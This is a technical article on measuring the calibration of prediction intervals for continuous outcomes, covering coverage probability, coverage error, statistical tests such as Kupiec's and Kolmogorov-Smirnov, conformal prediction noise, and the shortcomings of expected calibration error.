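# Measuring the calibration of prediction intervals for continuous outcomes: coverage error, PICP and the limits of expected calibration error

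## Prediction intervals and what it means for them to be calibrated

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future or unseen quantity with a stated probability, called the nominal level. For example, a forecaster might predict that tomorrow's temperature will be between 12 and 18 degrees, with a nominal level of 90%. Weather services, economists and statistical software produce such intervals for continuous outcomes, such as temperatures, prices and river levels, which can take any value along a scale. A set of intervals is calibrated when the intervals contain the outcomes as often as the nominal level implies. Statisticians have proposed many ways to measure how far a set is from being calibrated.

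A single-number forecast of a continuous outcome is almost always wrong by some amount, so forecasts of this kind can't be scored by the share that are correct. Prediction intervals can be scored by the share that contain the outcome, because each outcome either falls inside its interval or doesn't. Intervals are also more useful for making decisions. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the example of a sales manager who asks for a single forecast of demand and then has to decide how much stock to make. Making too much adds inventory costs and making too little loses sales, and a single figure doesn't show how large either risk is.

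### A range for an outcome, not for an average

A prediction interval is a range for one outcome that nobody has seen yet, such as the height of the next adult to be measured. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown number, such as the average height of all adults in a country. Many people confuse the two, and some textbooks call both confidence intervals.

A prediction interval for a single value can be much wider than a confidence interval for the average. Suppose individual values scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is estimated from 100 observations. The 90% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.16 to either side of the estimate, while the 90% prediction interval for the next value extends about 1.65. With 10,000 observations, the confidence interval shrinks to about 0.016 on either side, but the prediction interval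 barely changes because more data doesn't reduce the scatter of individual values.

In an experiment in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw 95% prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered randomised experiments in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

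### Reading an interval from a predictive distribution

Behind an interval there is often a fuller forecast. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible range of the outcome, and from it one can read quantiles: the 5% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, the 95% quantile the value it has a 95% chance of falling below. The range between those two contains the outcome with probability 90%, and leaves 5% on each side. This is the central, or equal-tailed, interval. For any nominal level $\lambda$, with $q(p)$ for the $p$-quantile, it runs

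$$\text{from } q\!\left(\tfrac{1-\lambda}{2}\right) \text{ to } q\!\left(\tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\right).$$

Most of what follows uses the example of a forecaster who issues a number each day, with errors (outcome minus forecast) that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 5% and 95% quantiles of that distribution are −1.645 and +1.645, so the correct central 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645, with a width of 3.29. For a forecast of 15 degrees, the interval runs from about 13.4 to 16.6 degrees. The correct central 50% interval is the forecast plus or minus 0.674, and the correct central 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96.

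This is a special case of the formula behind most published intervals, which Chatfield gives as the forecast plus or minus a normal quantile times the standard deviation of the forecast error. The formula relies on the assumptions that the forecast has no systematic bias, the errors are close to normal, and the forecaster knows how large they tend to be. The last assumption is usually the weakest, because forecasters tend to estimate the size of their errors from how well a model fits past data. Models fit the past better than they predict the future, partly because the model may be wrong and partly because the world changes. Chatfield notes that real intervals therefore tend to be too narrow. In the running example, a forecaster who took the standard deviation to be 0.8 would state a 90% interval of plus or minus 1.32, which would contain the outcome only about 81% of the time.

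The central interval is only one of many with the same nominal level. In the running example the range from the 1% quantile to the 91% quantile, from 2.33 below the forecast to 1.34 above it, also contains the outcome with probability 90%. It is wider, at 3.67, and lopsided. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, point out that for a continuous distribution the requirement of 90% probability never singles out one interval, so a forecaster has to add a further rule. One rule is to take equal tails. Another is to take the shortest range that has the required probability. (A third kind, the modal interval, starts from a fixed length and looks for the position that captures the most probability.)

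The equal-tailed and shortest intervals are the same for a symmetric bell curve, but they can be quite different for a skewed outcome. For example, if a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from about half a minute to 30 minutes, while the shortest runs from zero to 23 minutes. Both are correct 90% intervals, but the equal-tailed one leaves out the shortest waits, which are the most likely. Equal-tailed intervals are still the usual choice, and the interval score, a common way of grading intervals, favors them.

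### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% interval of 13.4 to 16.6 degrees. A temperature of 17 would not prove the forecast wrong, because a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. A single miss could disprove the forecast only if the forecaster had claimed certainty. A temperature of 15 would be weak support at best, because an interval with only a 50% chance of containing the outcome would also contain it half the time.

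An evaluator cannot check a forecast against the true probability, because the distribution that produced the outcome is hypothetical and only the forecasts and outcomes are available. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, describes the standard solution, which is to treat the stated probability as a claim about a collection of forecasts. Of many 95% intervals, about 95% should contain their outcomes. The forecasts may concern different days, places or quantities, and their intervals may have different centres and widths, since a hit always means that the outcome fell inside its interval. The collection has to be large, because even a perfect forecaster's share of hits strays from the nominal level in a small sample.

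It is also a mistake to apply the nominal level to several outcomes at once. Chatfield warns that a forecaster who gives a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year has not stated the chance that every month falls inside its interval. If the twelve months were independent and every interval were correct, at least one month would still fall outside its interval about 46% of the time.

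### Calibration and sharpness

Prediction intervals can easily contain the right share of outcomes. A forecaster in a town with a long weather record can find the range of past July temperatures that leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%, and forecast that range for every July day. As long as the climate holds steady, about 90% of days will fall inside it, but the forecast doesn't help predict whether tomorrow will be warmer than today.

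Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast, and it shows why calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, so no one can judge it from the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for intervals means how narrow. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before observing any outcomes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes sharpness as how informative the forecasts are, which is right as long as they are also calibrated. In the running example, an interval of plus or minus 0.1 is extremely sharp but contains the outcome only 8% of the time.

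Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation that separates the two. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that state, with the same standard deviation. Four artificial forecasters issued predictive distributions. The ideal one used the current state and gave exactly the right distribution, so its errors are those of the running example. The climatological one ignored the current state and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The other two used the current state but distorted it.

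| Forecaster | What it issued | Hits of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | The same long-run distribution every time | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | An even blend of the true distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's (after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill) | At random, a distribution 0.5 too high, 0.5 too low, or too spread out | 89.5% | 3.62 |

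All four have coverage within a percentage point of the nominal level. A test that only counted how often the intervals contained the outcome could barely distinguish them, even though the climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones and none of Hamill's forecasts was right. Over the whole set, his overly wide forecasts make up for his misplaced ones.

The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in the information they use. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a perfect weather model with the historical average. Both are equally calibrated, and the difference in sharpness comes purely from what each forecast takes into account. The model's forecasts would be sharper with more weather stations and vaguer with noisier measurements. However, information can only narrow the intervals so far. In the running example, the remaining scatter has a standard deviation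 of 1 even for someone who knows everything that can be known at the time, so an interval centred on the forecast must be at least 3.29 wide to cover 90% of outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues proposed the now widely cited rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest intervals. They conjectured that this leads to the ideal forecast. Whether it does depends on the definition of calibration, because they also constructed forecasts that pass a fairly weak calibration test yet are sharper than the true distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) contains a proof for a stricter kind, autocalibration, which requires that across all occasions when a forecaster issues the same distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest is also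 the best on average. Good overall coverage is a much weaker condition, so it is not enough to justify choosing the narrowest intervals.

### Intervals from past errors

A forecaster can also set the width of an interval from past errors, without assuming a normal distribution. The US National Hurricane Center (2026) does this for the cone on its storm maps. For each lead time, it measures how far storms were from their forecast positions over the previous five years and finds the distance that two-thirds of these errors did not exceed. For Atlantic storms in the 2026 season, that distance is 39 nautical miles at 24 hours ahead and 200 at 120 hours. The cone encloses circles with these radii along the forecast track, so its nominal level is about 67%, which is lower than many readers of the map may assume. An experimental version introduced in 2026 uses the 90th percentile of errors along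 and across the track.

Conformal prediction turns this habit into a method with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. One fits a model on half of the data, ranks the sizes of its errors on the other half, and uses one of the ranked errors as the cut-off. With 99 past errors and a nominal level of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest, and the interval is the new forecast plus or minus that amount. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be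 wide. A changing climate or market would violate the exchangeability condition.

### Three questions to ask of a set of intervals

The conformal guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, and users may want to know more than that. A measure of interval quality may address any of three questions, but few measures address more than one or two.

- How often do the intervals hit? This is a matter of comparing the share of hits with the nominal level.
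- Do they hit equally often for every kind of case? *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines this stronger demand, conditional coverage, as the nominal level holding for each set of circumstances known at the time of the forecast, and not merely across the whole mix.
- Are they informative? Here width counts, and a range that never changes from one day to the next is a bad sign.

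The climatological forecaster in the simulation does well only on the first question. Its 90% interval contains the outcome about 98% of the time when the current state is average and about 63% of the time when the state is two standard deviations above average, and it is the widest of the four.

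## Counting hits: coverage, coverage error and sampling error

To find out whether 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, an evaluator counts the hits and divides by the number of cases. The result is the measured coverage, or prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). For $N$ cases, where interval $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and the outcome is $y_i$,

$$\text{PICP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,\right].$$

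The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Suppose the temperature forecaster issues 90% intervals on ten days:

| Day | 90% interval | Outcome | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 to 16.6 | 15.2 | yes |
| 2 | 14.1 to 17.3 | 16.9 | yes |
| 3 | 12.0 to 15.2 | 11.6 | no |
| 4 | 11.5 to 14.7 | 13.0 | yes |
| 5 | 12.8 to 16.0 | 15.7 | yes |
| 6 | 15.0 to 18.2 | 18.4 | no |
| 7 | 16.3 to 19.5 | 17.1 | yes |
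| 8 | 15.9 to 19.1 | 16.0 | yes |
| 9 | 14.4 to 17.6 | 15.8 | yes |
| 10 | 13.7 to 16.9 | 14.2 | yes |

Eight of the ten intervals contain the outcome, so the PICP is 80%. The size of a miss doesn't affect the PICP, so day 3 would count the same if the temperature had been ten degrees too low.

Despite its name, the number computed here is a share, not a probability. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, defines the PICP as the probability that an interval contains its outcome and treats the observed share as an estimate of that probability. With only ten cases the estimate is rough, because a forecaster whose intervals have a true coverage of 90% would get eight or fewer hits about 26% of the time.

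### Coverage error, its sign and its names

Coverage error is measured coverage minus the nominal level. In the table it is 80% − 90% = −10 percentage points, which is under-coverage. A positive error is over-coverage. The absolute coverage error ignores the sign, so here it is 10 points.

The choice between signed and absolute error matters when averaging over several levels. If a forecaster's 50% intervals contain 45% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 95%, the signed errors average to zero and the absolute errors average to 5 points. However, chance alone can make the absolute error positive. With 100 cases, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals has an expected absolute error of about 2.4 points.

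Authors differ in what they call the error and in the sign they give it. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) call it the coverage gap in *pintervals*. One of the test statistics Valentin uses is the nominal level minus the measured coverage, which makes under-coverage positive. In banking, "hit" can mean what is called a miss here. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, uses it for a day when a loss exceeded the bank's stated limit.

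### How far chance moves the count

If every interval has the same true chance $c$ of containing its outcome, and one hit makes another neither more nor less likely, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, just like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of measured coverage is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{N}}.$$

At a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 0.95 points with 1,000. A perfect forecaster with 100 cases will often have a measured coverage of 87% or 93%, and occasionally 84% or 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

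This makes small coverage errors expensive to detect. Suppose the true coverage is 88% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing that it isn't 90%. Under the usual 5% test, the evaluator rejects when measured coverage is more than 1.96 standard errors from 90%. For a forecaster with 88% coverage to fall below that line 80% of the time, the line has to be 0.84 standard errors above 88%. The two-point gap must therefore be as wide as both distances together:

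$$0.02 = \frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.84\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which gives an $N$ of about 1,850. By the same calculation, it takes about 85 cases to detect a true coverage of 80%, about 320 to detect 85%, and more than 7,000 to detect 89%. The forecaster who understated the standard deviation as 0.8, and so had a coverage of 81%, would need about 110 days of forecasts to have an 80% chance of being caught.

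Many published checks have fewer cases than this. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, reanalysed a method that gave 95% intervals for the zero-point energies of 99 molecules. The measured coverage was 92%, with a standard error of 3 points, which is compatible with both 90% and 95%. Telling 92% from 95% reliably would take nearly 500 molecules. In another dataset, of 212 chemical reaction rates, two versions of a model had 95% intervals that contained 99% of the outcomes. This is good evidence of over-coverage, since Pernot calculates that 150 cases are enough to tell 99% from 95% with 80% power.

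### Confidence intervals when coverage is close to 100%

An evaluator can also report a confidence interval for the true coverage, which is the range of values consistent with the observed number of hits. The various methods for computing it disagree most when nearly all the prediction intervals hit.

The plain normal method takes the measured share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated as if the measured share were the true coverage. Wilson's method considers each possible true coverage in turn, calculates the standard error from that value, and keeps the value if the measured share is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The Clopper-Pearson method, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities directly. It keeps every true coverage for which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, both have a probability of 2.5% or more.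 The 95% confidence intervals from the three methods are:

| Hits | Plain normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

The normal method fails in the last two rows. With 99 hits, its range includes impossible values above 100% and excludes 95%. An evaluator would therefore conclude that a set of 95% intervals was too wide, even though the ranges from the other two methods include 95%. With 100 hits, the standard error is zero and the range is a single point, but 100 cases can't prove that the intervals never miss.

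Wilson's method is a good default. The exact method never has less than the stated confidence but usually has more, so its ranges tend to be wider than necessary. Pernot uses Wilson's method with a continuity correction, which widens the range slightly to account for hits being whole numbers.

### Kupiec's test of the hit rate

Bank regulators face the same problem with much rarer misses. A bank's value-at-risk is a loss that it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, commonly 1%. At 1%, it is the lower end of a one-sided 99% interval for the day's result, and a worse loss is a miss. *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995) introduced the standard test of whether misses occur at the stated rate.

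Suppose there are $x$ misses in $N$ cases, so that the observed miss rate is $\hat\pi = x/N$, and the stated miss rate is $p$. Kupiec's statistic compares how probable the record is under each rate:

$$LR = 2\ln\frac{(1-\hat\pi)^{N-x}\,\hat\pi^{\,x}}{(1-p)^{N-x}\,p^{\,x}}.$$

The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) states that the formula assumes independent misses and that the statistic's large-sample distribution is chi-squared with one degree of freedom. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting an accurate forecaster therefore rejects when the statistic is above 3.84.

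The test works for any interval. The ten temperature forecasts had two misses where the nominal level implies one, which gives a test statistic of 0.89, far too small to reject nominal coverage. With 20 misses in 100 cases, coverage is still 80%, but the statistic is 8.9, which is large enough to reject it.

At a 1% miss rate the test is much less reliable, because an accurate model has only 2.5 misses on average in a 250-day trading year. Lopez (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 10,000 such years and found that the 3.84 cut-off rejects 9.5% of accurate models, almost twice the intended share. Most of these rejections come from years with no misses, which an accurate model has about 8% of the time. The statistic is then 5.03, if zero times the logarithm of zero is treated as zero. Campbell regards the statistic as undefined for such years and suggests instead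 dividing the difference between the observed and stated miss rates by its standard error. For a year without misses this gives −1.59, which is not enough to reject the model.

The test also fails to detect many bad models. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank with a true 3% chance each day of exceeding its stated 1% limit. If the regulator rejects at eight misses in a year, the chance of catching this bank is 65%. With two years of data the chance rises to about 90%, but if profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would hold 20% too little capital in the meantime.

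US rules that took effect in 1998 used a simpler count over 250 days. Up to four misses had no consequences, five to nine raised the bank's capital requirement, and with ten or more the regulator deemed the model inaccurate. Campbell calculated Kupiec's statistic at these thresholds. An accurate model would produce a value at least as large as the one for four misses about 38% of the time, and at least as large as the one for ten misses much less than 1% of the time.

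### Testing many levels at once

When a forecaster issues a predictive distribution, the 50% intervals may be wrong even if the 90% intervals are right. Valentin's procedure covers all the levels and gives a single accept-or-reject decision.

In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator picks a set of levels, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, counts the hits at each one, and rejects calibration if any count is too far into either tail of its binomial distribution. If ten such tests were independent and each had a 5% risk of rejecting a perfect forecaster, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. The tests share the same outcomes, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk to 5% or less by dividing it among the tests, so that each of the ten has a risk of 0.5%.

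The correction is stricter than it has to be, because an outcome inside a forecaster's 50% interval is also inside the 60% interval, and neighbouring tests therefore give nearly the same result. Valentin's remedy is to replace the separate tests with one. Take a forecast of 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and an outcome of 16. The forecast gave a probability of $u = 0.84$ to values at or below 16. (This probability is known as the probability integral transform, or PIT.) Folding it around the middle gives

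$$v = |2u - 1| = 0.68,$$

which means that the outcome lies on the edge of the central 68% interval. Every central interval with a higher level contains it, and every one with a lower level misses it. Measured coverage at any level $\lambda$ is thus the share of cases in which $v$ is at most $\lambda$. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values of $v$ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for this using the largest gap between measured and nominal coverage across all levels. It rejects calibration if that gap is more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2N)}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of rejecting a calibrated forecaster. At a 5% risk, the limit is 13.6 percentage points with 100 cases and 7.1 with 365.

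Valentin reports that with 100 cases the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is more likely than the Bonferroni version to detect errors that are 10% more spread out than the forecaster stated. Neither test will detect them often, however, because the largest coverage gap they cause is less than 5 points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also weak at high levels, because its limit is the same at every level while chance variation is smaller near 100%. With 365 cases and 18 levels, the Bonferroni limit at the 95% level is about 3.4 points, less than half the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is stricter only for levels between about 30% and 70%.

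In safety work, intervals that are too narrow are dangerous, while intervals that are too wide mostly waste effort. Valentin therefore offers one-sided tests that reject only when coverage is too low. The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test considers only shortfalls, which lowers the limit to 6.4 points with 365 cases. If a forecaster fails, Valentin advises widening all the intervals until the test passes.

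This test can detect large biases and is effectively blind only to small ones, although Valentin describes it as effectively blind to any forecast that is systematically too high or too low. In the running example, a forecast that is always half a standard deviation too high reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 86%, and a year of data may well not reveal the drop. If the forecast is a full standard deviation too high, coverage falls to 74% and the test will almost certainly reject.

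Valentin applied these tests to a year of daily temperature forecasts from a simple regression on the previous 30 days. A two-sided test on the unfolded values rejected the forecasts because they had a small bias. The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test accepted them, but the Bonferroni version rejected them because coverage was slightly too low at several high levels. The Bonferroni result is more relevant for someone who relies on the 90% or 95% intervals, although Valentin counts the acceptance in favour of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

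**Tolerance bands.** With enough data, an evaluator will reject any real forecaster, since no forecast is perfect. A standard deviation that is wrong by 3% becomes detectable after roughly 2,000 cases, and one that is wrong by 0.1% after about two million, though neither error is likely to matter in practice. Valentin proposes choosing an acceptable shortfall in advance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, and rejecting only if the data show that coverage falls short by more than that. With a tolerance of 2 points, the Bonferroni version also accepted the weather forecasts.

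The acceptable coverage error depends on the interval's nominal level. A shortfall of two percentage points matters little for a 50% interval, but a 99% interval with the same shortfall misses three times as often as the forecaster stated, which is the bank's error in Kupiec's calculation.

### When hits are not independent

All of these tests require the hits to be independent, and in real forecasts they often aren't. The hits can be independent even when the outcomes depend on one another. For example, warm days tend to follow warm days, but if each one-day-ahead interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome given everything known the day before, the hits are still independent. Misses that cluster in time suggest that this condition has failed.

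Valentin's test for live monitoring relies on the same condition. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. After each hit or miss, the evaluator multiplies the score by the probability of that result under a chosen rival coverage and divides it by the probability under the nominal coverage. For 90% intervals and a rival of 80%, each miss doubles the score and each hit multiplies it by 0.89. If the score passes 20, the evaluator concludes that the intervals are too narrow. The risk of a false alarm stays below 5% however often the evaluator checks the score, whereas the binomial test is valid only for a number of cases fixed in advance. In simulations of a robot estimating its position while drifting off course, the alarm went off in 9 of 20 runs with strong drift, 3 of 20 with moderate drift and none with weak drift.

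Overlapping horizons break the condition even for a perfect forecaster. If someone makes a daily forecast of the total price change over the next ten days, successive forecasts share nine of their ten days, and one large price move can cause several misses in a row. If daily changes are independent and normal, 250 such forecasts give about as much information on coverage as 50 independent ones, and the standard error for 90% intervals is about 4.2 points instead of 1.9. The US bank rules based capital on ten-day losses but, as Lopez explains, checked the models on one-day losses. This avoids the overlap but leaves the ten-day figures unchecked.

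The same thing happens when one case has many targets. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Exact Stiefel Optimization for Probabilistic PLS*, report coverage close to the nominal level for a model that predicts one set of molecular measurements from another. In such data, a single patient or cell supplies many outcomes, and an unusual patient may cause many misses. If each case has $m$ outcomes and the hits within a case have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of measured coverage is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the binomial value. For 50 patients with 1,000 measurements each, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.13 points for 90% intervals. With a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard error is about 0.96 points, so the 50,000 intervals give about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. A simple remedy is to calculate coverage for each patient and see how much it varies between patients.

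Tests that ignore dependence usually reject too often. *Validation of Default Probabilities*, a paper about forecasts of loan defaults, shows in an empirical application that an evaluator who neglects the correlation between borrowers can reject forecasts that are performing well.

### The second source of noise in conformal intervals

Conformal intervals get their width from a set of past errors called the calibration sample, and a different sample would have given a different width. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee fixes only the average coverage over all possible calibration samples, while a user has just one. The coverage of that user's intervals is therefore random and may be above or below the nominal level.

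The distribution of this draw has a simple form. Suppose there are $n$ past errors and the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a new error is no larger than $t$. The true coverage of the intervals is then $F$ evaluated at the cut-off. As the proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows, applying $F$ to each of the past errors turns them into $n$ independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution of the errors. The coverage is the $k$-th smallest of these numbers, and that quantity follows a beta distribution:

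$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, $k$ is 901, the average coverage is 90% and the standard deviation is about 0.95 points. With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 3 points, and the true coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration samples and below 85% for about 6%. The beta distribution of coverage is exact if the errors are independent and have no ties. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with ties it is still a lower bound on the distribution of coverage.

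A user who wants more than good coverage on average can choose a larger cut-off. With 1,000 calibration cases, taking the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st gives about 95% confidence that the true coverage is at least 90%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) connects this kind of guarantee to the older theory of tolerance regions, which are ranges designed to contain a given share of a population with a given confidence.

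When an evaluator measures the coverage of conformal intervals on test data, the result includes binomial noise from the test cases and beta noise from the calibration sample. With 1,000 test cases and 1,000 calibration cases, the two are about equal, and their combined standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. Adding test cases reduces only the binomial noise, which becomes negligible at around a million test cases, according to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026).

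Randahl and colleagues suggest that if the coverage gap is larger than chance variation would explain, the past and new cases are not exchangeable. An evaluator who ignores the beta-distributed variation due to the calibration sample can wrongly reach that conclusion. Suppose the measured coverage is 88.8% with 1,000 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases. This is four binomial standard errors below 90%, but only 1.2 standard deviations below once the calibration sample is taken into account, so an evaluator should expect gaps of this size regularly. To test the method itself, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure with fresh calibration samples and average the results.

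## Why expected calibration error does not fit continuous outcomes

Most checks of stated probabilities in machine learning use the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of coverage error. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced ECE for classifiers, which assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard measure for neural networks. Because ECE is so familiar, evaluators also try to use it for prices, temperatures and ratings.

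### How ECE works for a classifier

A classifier names a category and states a confidence, which is the probability that the category is right. Confidence varies from case to case, so the evaluator first sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Within each bin, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the share of cases that the classifier got right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

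$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share correct and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

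Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.05.

Expected calibration error was originally defined for outcomes with two categories. It grouped predictions into ten bins and compared the predicted probability of one category with how often that category occurred. Guo and colleagues applied the formula to problems with many categories by considering only the category to which the model gave the highest probability. They found that the confidence of a small network of an older design roughly matched its accuracy on a set of photographs in 100 categories, while a newer network with 110 layers was more accurate but much too confident.

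ECE measures something that accuracy does not. In one simulation by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, a classifier was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.14. Adjusting its probabilities reduced the ECE to nearly zero without changing the accuracy.

Expected calibration error needs a yes-or-no event and a stated probability for that event. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and its confidence is the stated probability that it is right. A temperature forecast of 15 degrees does not define a yes-or-no event or state a probability.

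### An exact match almost never happens

Suppose the evaluator treats the temperature forecaster as a classifier and counts a forecast as right only if it equals the actual temperature. A continuous outcome has zero probability of equalling any particular number, so every forecast is wrong. The share of correct forecasts is zero in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence. If the 100 answers in the table were temperature forecasts with the same stated confidences, the ECE would be 0.75, whether the forecasts were usually off by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees. The forecaster could lower the ECE only by stating less confidence.

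Real thermometers round their readings, so forecasts sometimes match them exactly. In the running example, where forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, a forecast of 15 matches the reading about 4% of the time if the thermometer rounds to the nearest tenth, and about 38% of the time if it rounds to the nearest whole degree. The share of correct forecasts therefore depends on how the thermometer rounds, even though the forecasts are the same.

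### Counting near misses as correct

Rounding to a whole degree means accepting any temperature within half a degree of the forecast. An evaluator can also set the tolerance explicitly, but the measured calibration depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. In the running example, 38% of outcomes fall within 0.5 degrees of the forecast and 68% fall within 1 degree. A forecaster who is 60% confident of being right is therefore overconfident by 22 points with the first tolerance and underconfident by 8 points with the second. With a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, the same forecaster is calibrated.

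The forecaster can avoid this problem by reading a separate confidence for each tolerance from a predictive distribution. A forecaster with the right distribution then has an ECE of zero at every tolerance, apart from sampling error. The tolerance still determines how bad a wrong distribution looks. The forecaster who took the standard deviation to be 0.8 instead of 1 would get these results:

| Tolerance in degrees | Stated confidence | Share within tolerance | ECE |
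|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 46.8% | 38.3% | 0.085 |
| 1 | 78.9% | 68.3% | 0.106 |
| 1.5 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 0.073 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 0.003 |

If the tolerance is very small, the stated confidence and the share of forecasts counted as correct are both close to zero, and if it is very large, both are close to 100%. Any forecaster can therefore get an ECE near zero if the evaluator picks an extreme enough tolerance.

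Some researchers cut the range of the outcome into slices and treat each slice as a category. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) uses ten slices. The predicted category is the slice the model gives the most probability, and the ECE compares that probability with how often the outcome falls in that slice.

This makes ECE computable, but the result then depends on where the slice borders fall. Suppose the slices are 3 degrees wide and the forecaster again understates the standard deviation as 0.8. For a forecast in the middle of a slice, the stated confidence is 94% and the true probability is 87%. For a forecast on the border between two slices, each slice has a stated and a true probability of almost exactly 50%, so the error does not show up. If the range runs from the lowest outcome to the highest, a single extreme reading also widens every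 slice. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, warn that such workarounds can distort the uncertainty they are supposed to measure.

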